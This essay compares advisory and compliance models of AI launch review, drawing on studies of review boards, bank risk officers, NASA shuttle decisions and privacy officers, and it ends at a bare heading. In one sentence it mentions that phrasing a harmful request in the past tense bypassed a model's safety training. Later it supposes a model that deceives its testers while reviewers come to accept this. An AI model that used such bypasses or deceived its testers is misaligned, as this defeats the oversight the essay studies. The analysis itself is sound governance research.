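# Advisory and compliance models of internal AI safety governance

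## What the two models are and how to compare them

Internal AI safety governance is how a company that builds AI systems decides whether a system is safe enough to develop further, use or release. Laws constrain some of these decisions and outside testers examine some systems, but the company's own staff make most of the decisions, usually in a launch review, an internal examination of a product or AI model before release. Companies organise these reviews in two main ways. Under the advisory model, safety staff or outside experts give opinions that decision-makers may ignore. Under the compliance model, a product or AI model must pass a defined review against a written standard before it may proceed.

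Industry practice has moved from advice towards compliance. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do "responsible AI" work, the industry's broad name for work on the fairness, transparency, privacy and safety of AI systems. In the older studies, individual employees who cared about a problem lobbied for this work, and staff mostly improvised it. Studies from 2023 onwards describe specialised jobs, mandatory checklists and internal audits. About two thirds of the studies rely on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so they are much better evidence of what practitioners think of their reviews than of whether the reviews stop anything.

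### Five questions

Five questions tell the two models apart.

| Question | Advisory model | Compliance model |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review? | A team asks for an opinion, or an adviser hears of the project | The launch meets a written condition |
| Against what standard do reviewers judge? | Their own expertise | Written tests, thresholds or required documents |
| Who can say no? | Only the manager who owns the launch | The reviewers, subject to any formal override |
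| What record does the company keep? | Often none beyond emails | A file with findings, decision and names |
| What follows if someone skips or overrules the review? | Usually nothing | A blocked launch, an escalation or a penalty |

An advisory review happens only if someone chooses to start it, while a compliance review starts when a set condition is met, whether or not anyone on the team is worried. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) found both arrangements in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, for which they interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Eight of them had an internal board that reviewed algorithms. The boards in finance examined every model, and the riskier ones more closely, while one health-sector board looked only at what developers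 chose to bring. A rule that requires review only for public release leaves out internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. Such a review also comes late. As Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?*, release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor.

An adviser judges a product by experience, while a compliance reviewer compares it with a standard that the company wrote down in advance. That standard may be a list of tests or a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability that triggers required safeguards or a halt. Developers of the most advanced models usually put such thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards and who decides.

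Rosenbacke and colleagues apply a strict test of who can say no, under which recommending a stop, requesting a delay or publishing a concern does not count. Three of the eight boards that Hadley and colleagues describe fail that test because they had no decision power. The other five could block a model by majority vote, unanimous vote, consensus or a decision of the co-chairs, depending on the board. An override is a decision by a manager or executive to proceed against the reviewers' recommendation. It is therefore an ordinary use of a manager's authority in the advisory model, but an exception in the compliance model, where someone has to take responsibility for it.

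Advice may leave behind only a message or someone's memory of a meeting. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, a useful record would show where the evidence came from, who objected in advance and why, who made the decision, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and how things turned out. It would also name anyone who overrode a warning. The company has to record everything except the outcome before it acts. If it logs an objection afterwards, the entry shows that someone heard the objection, but not whether it could have changed anything.

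When a team ignores its advisers, the only consequences are those the advisers can bring about by complaining, resigning or going public. In a compliance system, a breach should have a consequence, which requires someone to notice it. If staff can skip a required review unnoticed, the review is in effect advisory. Few companies document whose job it is to notice breaches. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies' frameworks, gave seven of them a score of zero for involving internal audit, the function that checks whether a company's procedures operate as intended. Companies may audit more than they document.

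### One launch under each model

Suppose a company plans to release a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. It declines to recommend doses in short conversations, but after forty or fifty messages it starts recommending them, and some are dangerous. One engineer has seen this happen twice, and the launch is three weeks away.

Under the advisory model, the product manager can choose whether to consult the safety team. If the manager does, the engineer readily mentions the odd behaviour, since the conversation cannot by itself delay the launch. The adviser spends an afternoon testing long conversations, reproduces the fault and writes a memo recommending a month's delay. A vice-president weighs that against a promised date and launches with a warning label, while the memo stays in an inbox.

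Under the compliance model, the manager has to submit the chatbot for review because the release system will not publish it until a reviewer signs. The written standard requires 200 questions about doses, each in a fresh conversation, and the chatbot passes all 200. The engineer, who knows that the reviewer can delay the launch, answers only what is on the form, which has no question about long conversations. If the standard had covered them, the chatbot would have failed, and the vice-president could have released it only by signing an override for the board to read. Instead, the dangerous chatbot reaches the public because nobody found the fault, whereas at the company using the advisory model it did so because a manager disregarded a correct warning.

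Real companies mix the two models. The technology-sector board in the study by Hadley and colleagues examined documentation during the release process, much as a compliance body would, but had no power to decide. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a graded arrangement at the chipmaker NVIDIA. For AI models with the two lowest risk scores, engineering teams document their test results. A score of four requires a detailed risk assessment and approval by a business unit leader, and a score of five requires approval by an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee. Whoever assigns the score therefore also determines who has the power to refuse approval. Because companies mix the models, it makes more sense to apply the five questions to a particular review than to label a whole company.

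### Arguments for each model

The main argument for the advisory model is that written standards lag behind the technology. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model may fail. For example, researchers found that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense could bypass a model's safety training. A checklist written before that discovery probably would not have included the test, but an expert free to experiment might have found it by chance. The argument weakens as a risk becomes familiar, because experts can then write down what they look for.

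Engineers may also speak more freely to someone who cannot stop their launch, though the evidence for this is indirect. The professionals interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) described pressure and financial incentives to assess systems in ways that would pass their companies' compliance processes, and said bonuses often depended on goals such as compliance certification. This is a reason to distrust what people tell a gatekeeper, but it does not show that they would tell an adviser more. Engineers may well stop confiding in an adviser whose warnings never change anything.

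Another objection to required review is that review bodies tend to multiply. Stanford Law School's *A Paralysis Prescription*, an essay that offers no data, criticises a consultants' white paper for prescribing at least seven oversight bodies for a company's AI projects. The essay argues that each body adds a delay, and that all of them approve superficially because the members of each assume the others have looked closely. It accepts that deliberate friction may suit health care or finance. Its criticism applies much less to a single review with a single owner than to a series of committees.

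One argument for required review is that it reaches teams that would never ask for advice. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) studies how to engage practitioners who do not already champion responsible AI (RAI), and its title illustrates the problem. A team that sees no risk in its product sees no reason to consult anyone, and such teams are also the most likely to have missed something. Required review also leaves a record that a board, regulator or court can later use to find out who knew what.

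A compliance procedure can also survive changes of staff. An adviser's influence often rests on personal standing and one sympathetic executive. Interviewees told Hadley and colleagues that relying on a single approver caused disruption when that person left, and one said that responsible AI staff were often among the first to lose their jobs. A procedure built into the release process does not depend on any one person in this way, though it still depends on a budget set by executives.

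The standard complaint against the compliance model is box-checking, which means completing the required steps of a review without seriously examining the risk. In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners feared that a lack of time and staff was turning their own processes into "check-the-box" exercises. Sociologists have described related failures in other industries, which they call decoupling (a gap between an organisation's formal structure and what its staff do) and symbolic compliance (creating offices and procedures that signal obedience to a rule without changing the conduct it targets).

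### The chance of a catch

These arguments concern different stages of one process, which suggests a way to weigh them against each other. Say that a review makes a catch when the company stops or repairs a risky launch because of it. Then:

chance of a catch = reach × detection × action

Reach is the chance that a risky launch comes before the reviewers. Detection is the chance that they see the problem if the launch reaches them. Action is the chance that the company stops or changes the launch if they see the problem. Because the three are multiplied, one very low figure makes the product low, however high the others are. The following numbers are invented.

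| Review | Reach | Detection | Action | Chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, when new | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Compliance, under overload | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.13 |

The advisers detect most of the problems in the launches they review, but they never see half of the risky launches, and managers disregard half of their warnings. The new compliance review catches more than twice as many problems with less perceptive reviewers, because it covers 95% of risky launches and the company acts on 90% of its findings. Together these rates give 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The advisers' overall catch rate is 0.20, so the compliance review does better only while its reviewers detect more than 0.20 ÷ 0.855, or about 23%, of the problems in the launches they review. If the number of launches grows but the number of reviewers does not, detection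 may fall below that level. The company would then be worse off than with advisers, even with every form complete.

Reviewers in other fields seem to let more through when they have less time. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) followed individual patent examiners through promotions that cut the time allowed for each application. It found that examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them after such promotions. Because the study followed the same people over time, differences between strict and lenient examiners are unlikely to explain the result.

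Evidence from medicine is more contested. Harvard News Office (2008) reported research by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, who linked the deadlines of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to later safety problems with the drugs it approved. Many approvals came right up against the deadline. The FDA disagreed and prepared a rebuttal, according to Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*

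The evidence for AI consists of practitioners' accounts, with no comparable measurements. Practitioners in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed often worked to schedules set by product teams, and some said they could manage only surface-level checks for bias. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for what accumulates when a company trains or deploys a new generation of models before it has properly assessed the uncertainties and incidents of the last one.

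The obvious remedy is to combine the strengths of both models. Required review by experts who detect as much as the advisers do would give 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 0.68. If engineers become guarded as soon as reviewers can stop a launch, as the candour argument holds, then raising action lowers detection and the company cannot reach 0.68. If the advisers detect more mainly because they have more skill and time, the company can pay for the same skill and time in its required reviews.

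The comparison also has to count the times reviewers object to launches that would have done no harm. Suppose that 10 of 100 launches are risky, and that reviewers under either model wrongly object to one in ten of the harmless launches they see (these figures are also invented). With the same reach and action as before, the advisory review yields 2 catches and holds up about 2 harmless launches, while the new compliance review yields about 4 catches and holds up nearly 8. Each additional catch therefore comes with between two and three more needless delays. Those delays are easy to justify for a chatbot that may recommend a fatal dose but not for one that may recommend a dull film, which is why many companies grade their reviews by risk.

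Review can also delay launches that it approves. At one financial firm in the study by Hadley and colleagues, low-risk approvals were almost instant, but complex ones took from two weeks to a month. One health organisation's full process could last more than a year. Bengio and colleagues observe that a company that delays a model for further testing also risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. This risk gives executives a constant motive to shorten or override the review.

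### Why the public record misleads

Outsiders can rarely quantify reach, detection or action because developers keep much of the relevant information private. Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice. The information that does become public is skewed toward failures. A harmful launch makes news, but when reviewers find a fault and engineers repair it before release, there is no event to report, and the company has little desire to publicize the near miss.

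Comparing companies by their public scandals can hide a large difference between their reviews. Suppose two companies each have 100 risky launches, and one company's review catches 43 of them while the other's catches 20. If one in ten of the uncaught launches becomes a public scandal, the first company has about six scandals and the second has eight. The two look much alike to a newspaper reader, though the first company's review catches more than twice as many dangerous launches.

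Companies also have trouble telling what their own reviews catch. Nearly all the interviewees with a review board struggled to tell Hadley and colleagues how they would measure its success. One financial firm used the absence of public failures, which could result from luck as well as good reviewing. A published count of stopped launches would also be hard to interpret because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, frequent stops may mean either vigilant reviewers or careless work before review. They put more weight on the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, before a stop was necessary.

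Published cases probably also overrepresent advisers whom executives ignored, compared with compliance reviewers who missed a problem. An ignored adviser has a memo to show and a reason to complain, and sometimes talks to a reporter. A hurried compliance review leaves a signed form, and nobody involved has much reason to call attention to it.

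## What studies of banks, NASA and equal-opportunity offices found

Other industries set up safety, compliance and risk offices decades before AI companies did, and outsiders have been able to study some of them closely. US employers report the make-up of their workforces to the government, banks disclose their derivatives, and official inquiries published NASA's internal records after it lost two space shuttles. Sociologists have drawn partly on these cases to explain how a review can keep following its procedures after it has stopped affecting decisions.

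### How reviews lose touch with the work

The decoupling explanation starts from Meyer and Rowan's (1977) argument in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many departments exist because outsiders expect them. A firm without a safety department looks negligent to courts, insurers and its own workers, whether or not having one would prevent accidents. A department gives the firm legitimacy, which brings money and protection from criticism.

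A general rule may not fit a particular case, may slow production or may contradict another rule. Managers would lose legitimacy by dropping the rule and disrupt the work by enforcing it strictly, so they keep it but loosen its connection to what people do. They delegate the work to professionals and seldom inspect it. They set vague goals and measure activity instead of results, as when a hospital counts treatments but not cures. Inspections become ceremonial, since a real one might expose the gap between the rule and the work. Everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job properly, which Meyer and Rowan call the logic of confidence.

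Decoupling does not require dishonesty, since staff may believe in the procedure and work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. Meyer and Rowan offered a theory with illustrations but no data, and they took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse. Their theory predicts that decoupling will be common where outsiders cannot easily judge the output. For example, it is much harder to inspect what a school has taught than to inspect a car. Safety review is closer to the school, because its best result is that no accident happens.

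Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, explained why the legal system may fail to correct the gap. Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance, set out in the article *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) and developed in the book *Working Law* (2016), begins with a vague statute. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers but did not specify how to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers responded with measures they knew how to build, such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. They also had a professional interest in these measures. UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), the abstract of a talk by the sociologist Frank Dobbin, mentions research showing that compliance professionals exaggerate the likelihood of government penalties and so enlarge their own role.

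Once most large employers had equal-opportunity offices, judges began to treat having one as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether it worked, so employers could satisfy the law with a structure that employers had designed. In a 2011 study, Edelman and colleagues examined a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to these structures.

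*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting professor Michael Power, describes auditing from the inspector's side. Governments and investors want assurance about far more activities than anyone can examine directly, so auditors mostly check an organisation's own controls. In a hospital, for example, they check whether there is a procedure for reviewing errors and look much less at the errors themselves. Organisations respond by producing what auditors can check, mostly documents. A clean audit then shows that the controls are in order on paper, but the public takes it as assurance about the work. When a scandal exposes the difference, politicians usually demand more auditing, which leads to the same problem.

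Power saw two ways audits can fail. An audit may remain a ritual at the edge of the organisation without changing the work, which is decoupling again. Or it may "colonise" the work, so that staff do whatever the audit can measure. For example, an AI tester might drop an exploratory experiment because the form has no place for its result. Power based his argument on his interpretation of many cases, mostly British, and it is hard to test because an audit's benefits are about as hard to observe as its failures.

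### Which diversity measures changed management

Workplace diversity offers a better test because the result can be counted. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, examined seven common diversity measures at 708 private US workplaces between 1971 and 2002. They took the composition of management from annual reports to the federal government and asked personnel managers by telephone when each measure began. Their statistical model compared each workplace before and after it adopted a measure, and adjusted for nationwide changes from year to year. This kept lasting differences between employers, such as a long-standing commitment to diversity, from being mistaken for effects of the measures.

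The table shows how the odds that a manager came from each group changed after a workplace adopted the measure. The odds are the share of managers who are from the group divided by the share who are not from it. A dash means no statistically significant change.

| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
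| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training for managers | – | −7% | – |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | – | −8% |
| Networking programme | +8% | – | −9% |
| Mentoring programme | – | +24% | – |

Plans, committees and full-time staff were the only measures that helped at least two of the three groups and harmed none. Each makes particular people responsible for progress. Training, the most popular measure that the government did not require, had no effect or made matters worse. The effects are modest in absolute terms. The 27% rise for black women after employers created committees took them from 1.4% of managers to 1.8%.

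Some of the other measures also worked better where someone was responsible for diversity. Training, for example, was followed by gains for white women in those workplaces. Signing a government contract, which made an employer subject to affirmative action rules, brought no gain by itself. But after federal officials reviewed a contractor's compliance, the odds for white women and for black men each rose by about 8%. This fits the view that formal rules have no effect until someone checks compliance.

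Employers did not adopt these measures at random. A new chief executive might have created a committee and promoted more women in the same year, making the committee look effective when the executive had caused the change. Kalev and colleagues looked for signs of such hidden events in the two and three years before adoption, and also reran the analysis on adopters alone. The results barely changed. The researchers could not measure how far anyone rose within management, because the federal reports put nearly all managers in one category.

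The committees' strong results complicate the comparison of advisory and compliance models. These committees monitored progress and proposed remedies, but the study did not record whether any of them could block a hire. The results are therefore evidence for having a named owner, but little evidence for or against a veto. A persistent committee can also change the make-up of management through many small decisions, even if it loses most of the arguments, whereas a launch review may have only one decision to influence.

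Symbolic offices can also have indirect effects. Kalev and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Edelman and Stephen Petterson in which equal-opportunity departments did not increase diversity on their own but did expand recruitment programmes, which increased diversity.

### Two studies of bank risk officers

Making one person responsible for a goal can also work against that goal. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and many banks responded by appointing a chief risk officer, an executive who monitors the whole bank's exposure to losses. Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin studied what these banks did next in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017).

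They examined the derivatives of the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010, according to an account from the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a bond or a currency. Banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds, which were swaps, credit derivatives and options traded privately between two parties. They were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer. If these banks had been trading more derivatives of every kind, they would probably have increased their use of both groups.

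Pernell and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The first is that risk managers had their own agenda. They had lost influence during the boom of the 1990s and won it back by promising to raise profits for a given amount of risk. Pernell told Newswise that they came to see a bank's safety margin as waste, and derivatives as a tool for raising risk to the permitted limit. A risk manager who did this could obey every limit and still make the bank more fragile. The second, which Pernell and colleagues call organisational licensing, is that trading-desk managers policed themselves less once their bank had an executive for risk, because risk now seemed to be somebody else's job.

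Supervision of the risk officers seems to have mattered. According to UC Irvine's summary of Dobbin's talk, chief executives with substantial shareholdings and institutional investors with large positions restrained them. Many Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers but had far less trouble with derivatives. Pernell does not know whether the Canadian officers had a different agenda or stricter superiors.

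The economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013). For an earlier version of the study, they built an index of how strong risk management was at each of the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies. The index covered whether the company had a chief risk officer, how senior and well paid that officer was compared with other executives, and how active and experienced the board's risk committee was. Companies that scored high in 2006, before the financial crisis, held fewer of the mortgage securities that later collapsed and traded derivatives less actively. They had a smaller proportion of bad loans, and their stock carried less risk of extreme losses in 2007 and 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each company with itself over time and found that higher scores went with lower risk between 2000 and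 2008.

Much of the difference between the studies' findings comes from what they measured. Pernell and colleagues looked at whether a bank had a chief risk officer, so a bank that gave the title to a junior employee whom traders ignored would count the same as one that gave it to a powerful executive. Ellul and Yerramilli would have given the first bank a low score. The studies also measured different outcomes. A bank that holds more derivatives doesn't necessarily lose more money, since it can use them to offset risks it already has.

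That resolves only part of the disagreement, since both studies looked at derivatives and found opposite patterns. Weak officers cannot easily explain the result Pernell and colleagues found, because on their account banks gave these executives a good deal more power. The remaining dispute is over how powerful risk officers use their power. Both studies may also suffer from selection bias. A cautious board may both pay its risk officer well and avoid dubious mortgages, and a bank that plans to expand its derivatives business may appoint a risk officer in preparation. The most plausible reading is that rank and pay help officers who aim to avoid losses, but are dangerous when given to officers who aim to use all the permitted risk. Neither study directly tested how rank and pay combine with an officer's aims.

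Congress could legislate for only part of risk oversight. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* explains that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee with an independent chair, quarterly meetings and at least one expert. Banks with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer. Regulators can check whether banks meet these requirements, but it is much harder to check whether traders listen to risk managers. JPMorgan Chase already had both a committee and a chief risk officer when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) uses this case to question the value of the mandate, though one loss is weak evidence.

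### Challenger

NASA's space shuttle programme required a flight readiness review before each launch. The review passed through four levels, from the contractors who built the parts up to senior officials in Washington. Engineers had to document every known problem and justify flying with it, and contractors had to certify their hardware in writing. On the five questions that separate the two models, this was a strict compliance system. Officials used it to approve the launch of Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard.

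The cause was a joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The gas was not supposed to damage the rings, but it did on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Engineers investigated, concluded that enough of the ring remained to hold the seal, and recommended flying again. The next flight was fine. When damage recurred, they repeated the analysis, and as it got worse, they widened the range of damage they considered acceptable.

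In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study based largely on NASA's own documents, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described what she called the normalization of deviance. She repeatedly found the same sequence, in which a sign of danger appeared, engineers formally acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each safe return then served as evidence in the next review. On this account, the people who launched Challenger followed the rules, and in doing so gradually redefined a serious fault as a normal one. Higher levels of review did not correct them because each level received a shorter summary than the one below.

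The records show that people can document a danger extensively under a mandatory system without acting on it. In 1982 NASA reclassified the joint as a part that had no dependable backup and could destroy the shuttle if it failed, then waived its own requirement for a backup. In July 1985, after more severe damage, the booster manager Lawrence Mulloy placed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last.

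On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended by telephone that NASA wait. The forecast implied that the O-rings would be at about 29°F (−2°C), and the coldest previous launch, at 53°F (12°C), had shown some of the worst leakage. Mulloy objected that gas had also leaked past a ring at 75°F. Thiokol's managers asked for a private break. During it, one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation over their engineers' objections, and one of them signed the approval. The officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the dispute.

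The engineers were right, but their charts did not prove it. They had plotted only the flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern by temperature. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, added the undamaged flights. Three of the 20 launches at 66°F or warmer had damaged rings, compared with all four launches at 63°F or colder. Nobody showed that comparison to the people deciding whether to launch. The programme demanded numbers and gave little weight to a worry that the engineers could not yet quantify. The engineers came away feeling that they had to prove the launch unsafe, when the review normally required proof that it was safe.

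The launch was certain to come before reviewers (reach), and some of them detected the problem (detection), but no one stopped the launch (action). Managers at several levels could have vetoed it, but those at Thiokol were answerable for keeping their customer satisfied, and those at NASA either doubted the evidence or did not know about it.

At least one engineer had not come to accept the damage as normal. Six months before the Challenger launch, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol wrote to management that a joint failure could cause a catastrophe and cost lives. The Rogers Commission therefore put more weight than Vaughan did on a flawed decision process and on managers who failed to pass warnings upward. The two explanations imply different remedies. New managers and a clear route to the top should fix the problem if particular managers suppressed a warning, but if Vaughan is right, new managers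 would probably repeat it.

### Columbia and the control of waivers

NASA repeated the pattern that had led to the loss of Challenger. On 1 February 2003, Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. All seven crew members died, as they had on Challenger. The shuttle's specifications did not permit foam to come off the fuel tank, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that it had done so on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. NASA had come to regard the foam loss as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the damaged wing, but managers did not obtain them.

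The board, which drew on Vaughan's work, traced much of this to how NASA handled exceptions. The shuttle programme, which needed to launch on time, also granted the waivers from its own requirements. More than 3,000 of the shuttle's most critical parts flew under waivers, and NASA had not reviewed over a third of those waivers in ten years.

The board recommended an independent technical authority. It would maintain the technical standards, and only it could grant waivers to them. It would decide which events counted as anomalies, so that a manager could not reclassify a warning as a maintenance matter. It would also independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

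NASA strengthened the independence of its engineers and safety staff, though not exactly in this form. The shuttle flew another 22 times without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence that the changes made it safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three even if nothing had improved.

NASA's 2006 decision to launch Discovery is more informative. The agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against the launch because foam might still break away from part of the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and explained publicly that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station. Discovery returned safely, but, as Vaughan warns, a safe return does not show that the risk was acceptable. Unlike in 1986, the objection reached the person who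 made the decision, and everyone knew who that person was.

### What carries over to AI companies

An AI company that appoints a head of safety because regulators or customers expect one may not get safer launches. That should depend on what the person is trying to achieve and on whether anyone checks the results. The bank research gives a reason to ask how a company rewards its safety staff. Much of their work is finding safeguards that make a launch possible. This is valuable, but it resembles the work of a risk officer who helps a bank take as much risk as its limit allows. If all the safety staff do this, nobody has the job of arguing for a margin of safety.

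Another likely effect is licensing, in which product engineers test less carefully because a safety team exists. The review would then have to catch more faults than before just to keep the company as safe as it was. A company could check for this by counting the faults that product teams find on their own before and after it introduces a required review. The diversity study suggests that outside inspection would help, although federal officials inspecting an employer could count its workforce, and safety may be harder to measure.

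Normalization of deviance would appear in the exceptions the company accepts. Suppose a model sometimes deceives its testers, reviewers accept this because it seems harmless, and the release goes well. At the next review, that release becomes a reason to accept slightly more deception. A fairly direct application of the Columbia board's remedy would give every accepted exception an expiry date and allow only someone with no stake in the launch date to renew it.

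The analogy is weakest where that remedy depends on settled requirements, because AI developers have few of them. Shuttle engineers could look up a specification and see that foam was not supposed to come off, and investigators could measure the drift from it years later. AI developers have no agreed figure for how often a model may deceive its testers, and often no agreed way to measure it. When a model fails a test, reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether the fault lies in the model or in the test. A company that wrote its own threshold can also rewrite it, and would then record a new standard where NASA would have recorded a waiver. An independent authority at an AI company would therefore need control over changes to the standard as well as exceptions to it.

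Other differences partly offset one another. A company can often restrict or withdraw a chatbot within hours, whereas a shuttle cannot be repaired during a launch, so a lighter review is reasonable for some AI products. But a company cannot recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are on other people's computers. NASA flew a handful of missions a year on hardware that changed slowly. AI companies release new models far more often, so one safe release is even weaker evidence that the next will be safe, and reviewers have less time to notice a trend.

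The lack of standards weakens some of the four ideas more than others. It makes normalization harder to recognise, because there is no fixed standard against which to measure drift. But Edelman's theory starts from vague rules and holds that the people who must obey them have the most influence over what obedience means. AI companies are now developing many of the practices that regulators and judges will later use to decide whether the companies were careful.

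## What privacy and AI ethics staff told researchers

Privacy work is a close precedent for AI ethics work. Privacy law also often left companies to work out what their duties required, and many appointed a chief privacy officer to do it. Researchers who interviewed these officers and their colleagues disagree about whether the officers changed how companies treat personal data or mainly produced paperwork. The same question arises in later interviews with AI ethics staff, though most of them had much less power than a chief privacy officer.

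### The dispute over privacy officers

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, of the University of California, Berkeley, concluded that privacy officers did best with wide discretion and access to top executives. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, they interviewed US chief privacy officers whom peers had identified as leaders. *Privacy in Europe* (2013) added interviews in Germany, Spain and France, for a total of more than 60 between 2008 and 2012. Their 2015 book, *Privacy on the Ground*, also covered Britain and drew on over 100 interviews.

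American privacy law had few general rules. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, punished practices it judged unfair or deceptive, and most states made companies disclose data breaches. The law did not tell executives how much protection was enough, so they relied on the privacy officer's judgement. One officer's bosses asked for a wonderful privacy programme and left the officer to define it. These officers spent about half their time with regulators, advocates and other outsiders. They also placed trained staff inside business units, where problems could surface while a product was still being designed. One officer had twenty full-time privacy staff and directed 300 other employees.

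Spain had a detailed law and an agency that imposed large fines. Spanish privacy officers concentrated on compliance, though many thought full compliance was impossible. One tracked it on a dashboard that stood at 82% and treated the other 18% as a risk the company accepted. Another said that companies with millions of customers budgeted for fines as if they were a tax. The officers complained that this approach kept them away from the people who designed products. Germany's law was also strict, but its leading companies resembled the American ones, so strict law cannot be the whole explanation. Bamberger and Mulligan point out that German officers also had to interpret broader ideas, such as human dignity and fairness to employees, and that works councils supported them.

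The successful officers had more authority than the advisory model gives advisers. At one German company, a software project received funding only after the privacy staff approved it, and one American officer could send auditors into a business unit. The officers relied on their own expertise, as advisers do, but some could also refuse approval. Their success is therefore stronger evidence against rigid standards than against required review.

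These accounts also show how companies organised privacy work, and only indirectly how it affected their products. Bamberger and Mulligan came closest to describing an outcome when they told the law professor Daniel Solove about Yahoo. In 2004 Yahoo gave the Chinese government information that identified the journalist Shi Tao, who went to prison. Several years later it fought the US National Security Agency's demands for customer data in a secret court. Bamberger and Mulligan said the law had not changed, but Yahoo had given its privacy staff more power and money. However, the Shi Tao case had also led to lawsuits and a congressional hearing, which might have made executives more careful anyway.

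Ari Waldman, a legal scholar and sociologist, was much more critical. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) draws on Waldman's interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and executives of firms that sell compliance products. It applies Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance to privacy, arguing that training sessions, audits and paper trails stand in for actual protection. Waldman's later book, *Industry Unbound*, is based on nearly four years of interviews, surveys and observation. According to a review in Jotwell, it describes technology companies that limit their privacy staff's influence and turn their work towards collecting more data. Waldman told TeachPrivacy that corporate structures co-opt even people who care about privacy, so internal governance is flawed as an approach. The privacy lawyer Al Gidari disagreed, telling Axios for *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) that it was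 wrong to conclude that assessments do not work.

Part of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers asked. Bamberger and Mulligan chose companies with a reputation for good practice and relied most on the person in charge, though they also read internal documents and spoke to engineers. A privacy chief can describe the whole programme but is less likely than an engineer to know whether anyone reads the forms. Timing may also matter. Bamberger and Mulligan finished their European interviews in 2012, while Waldman wrote when companies were building new structures to comply with new laws in Europe and California. If detailed rules and large fines produce a compliance mentality, as they seemed to in Spain, a later researcher would find more of it.

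The two sides also disagree about what vague law does. Bamberger and Mulligan argue that it makes executives depend on an expert, while Waldman argues that it lets a company choose the interpretation that suits it, and that the expert is on the company's payroll. Both can happen, just as a powerful bank risk officer could either restrain traders or help them use up the permitted risk. Gulati-Gilbert and Weitzner, in *Privacy Law in Practice*, see reason for both optimism and alarm in the earlier research, since privacy staff know their subject but their organisations hinder them. Settling the dispute would require data on what happened to users' information under strong and weak officers, but both sides rely mainly on interviews and observation.

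### Influence without authority

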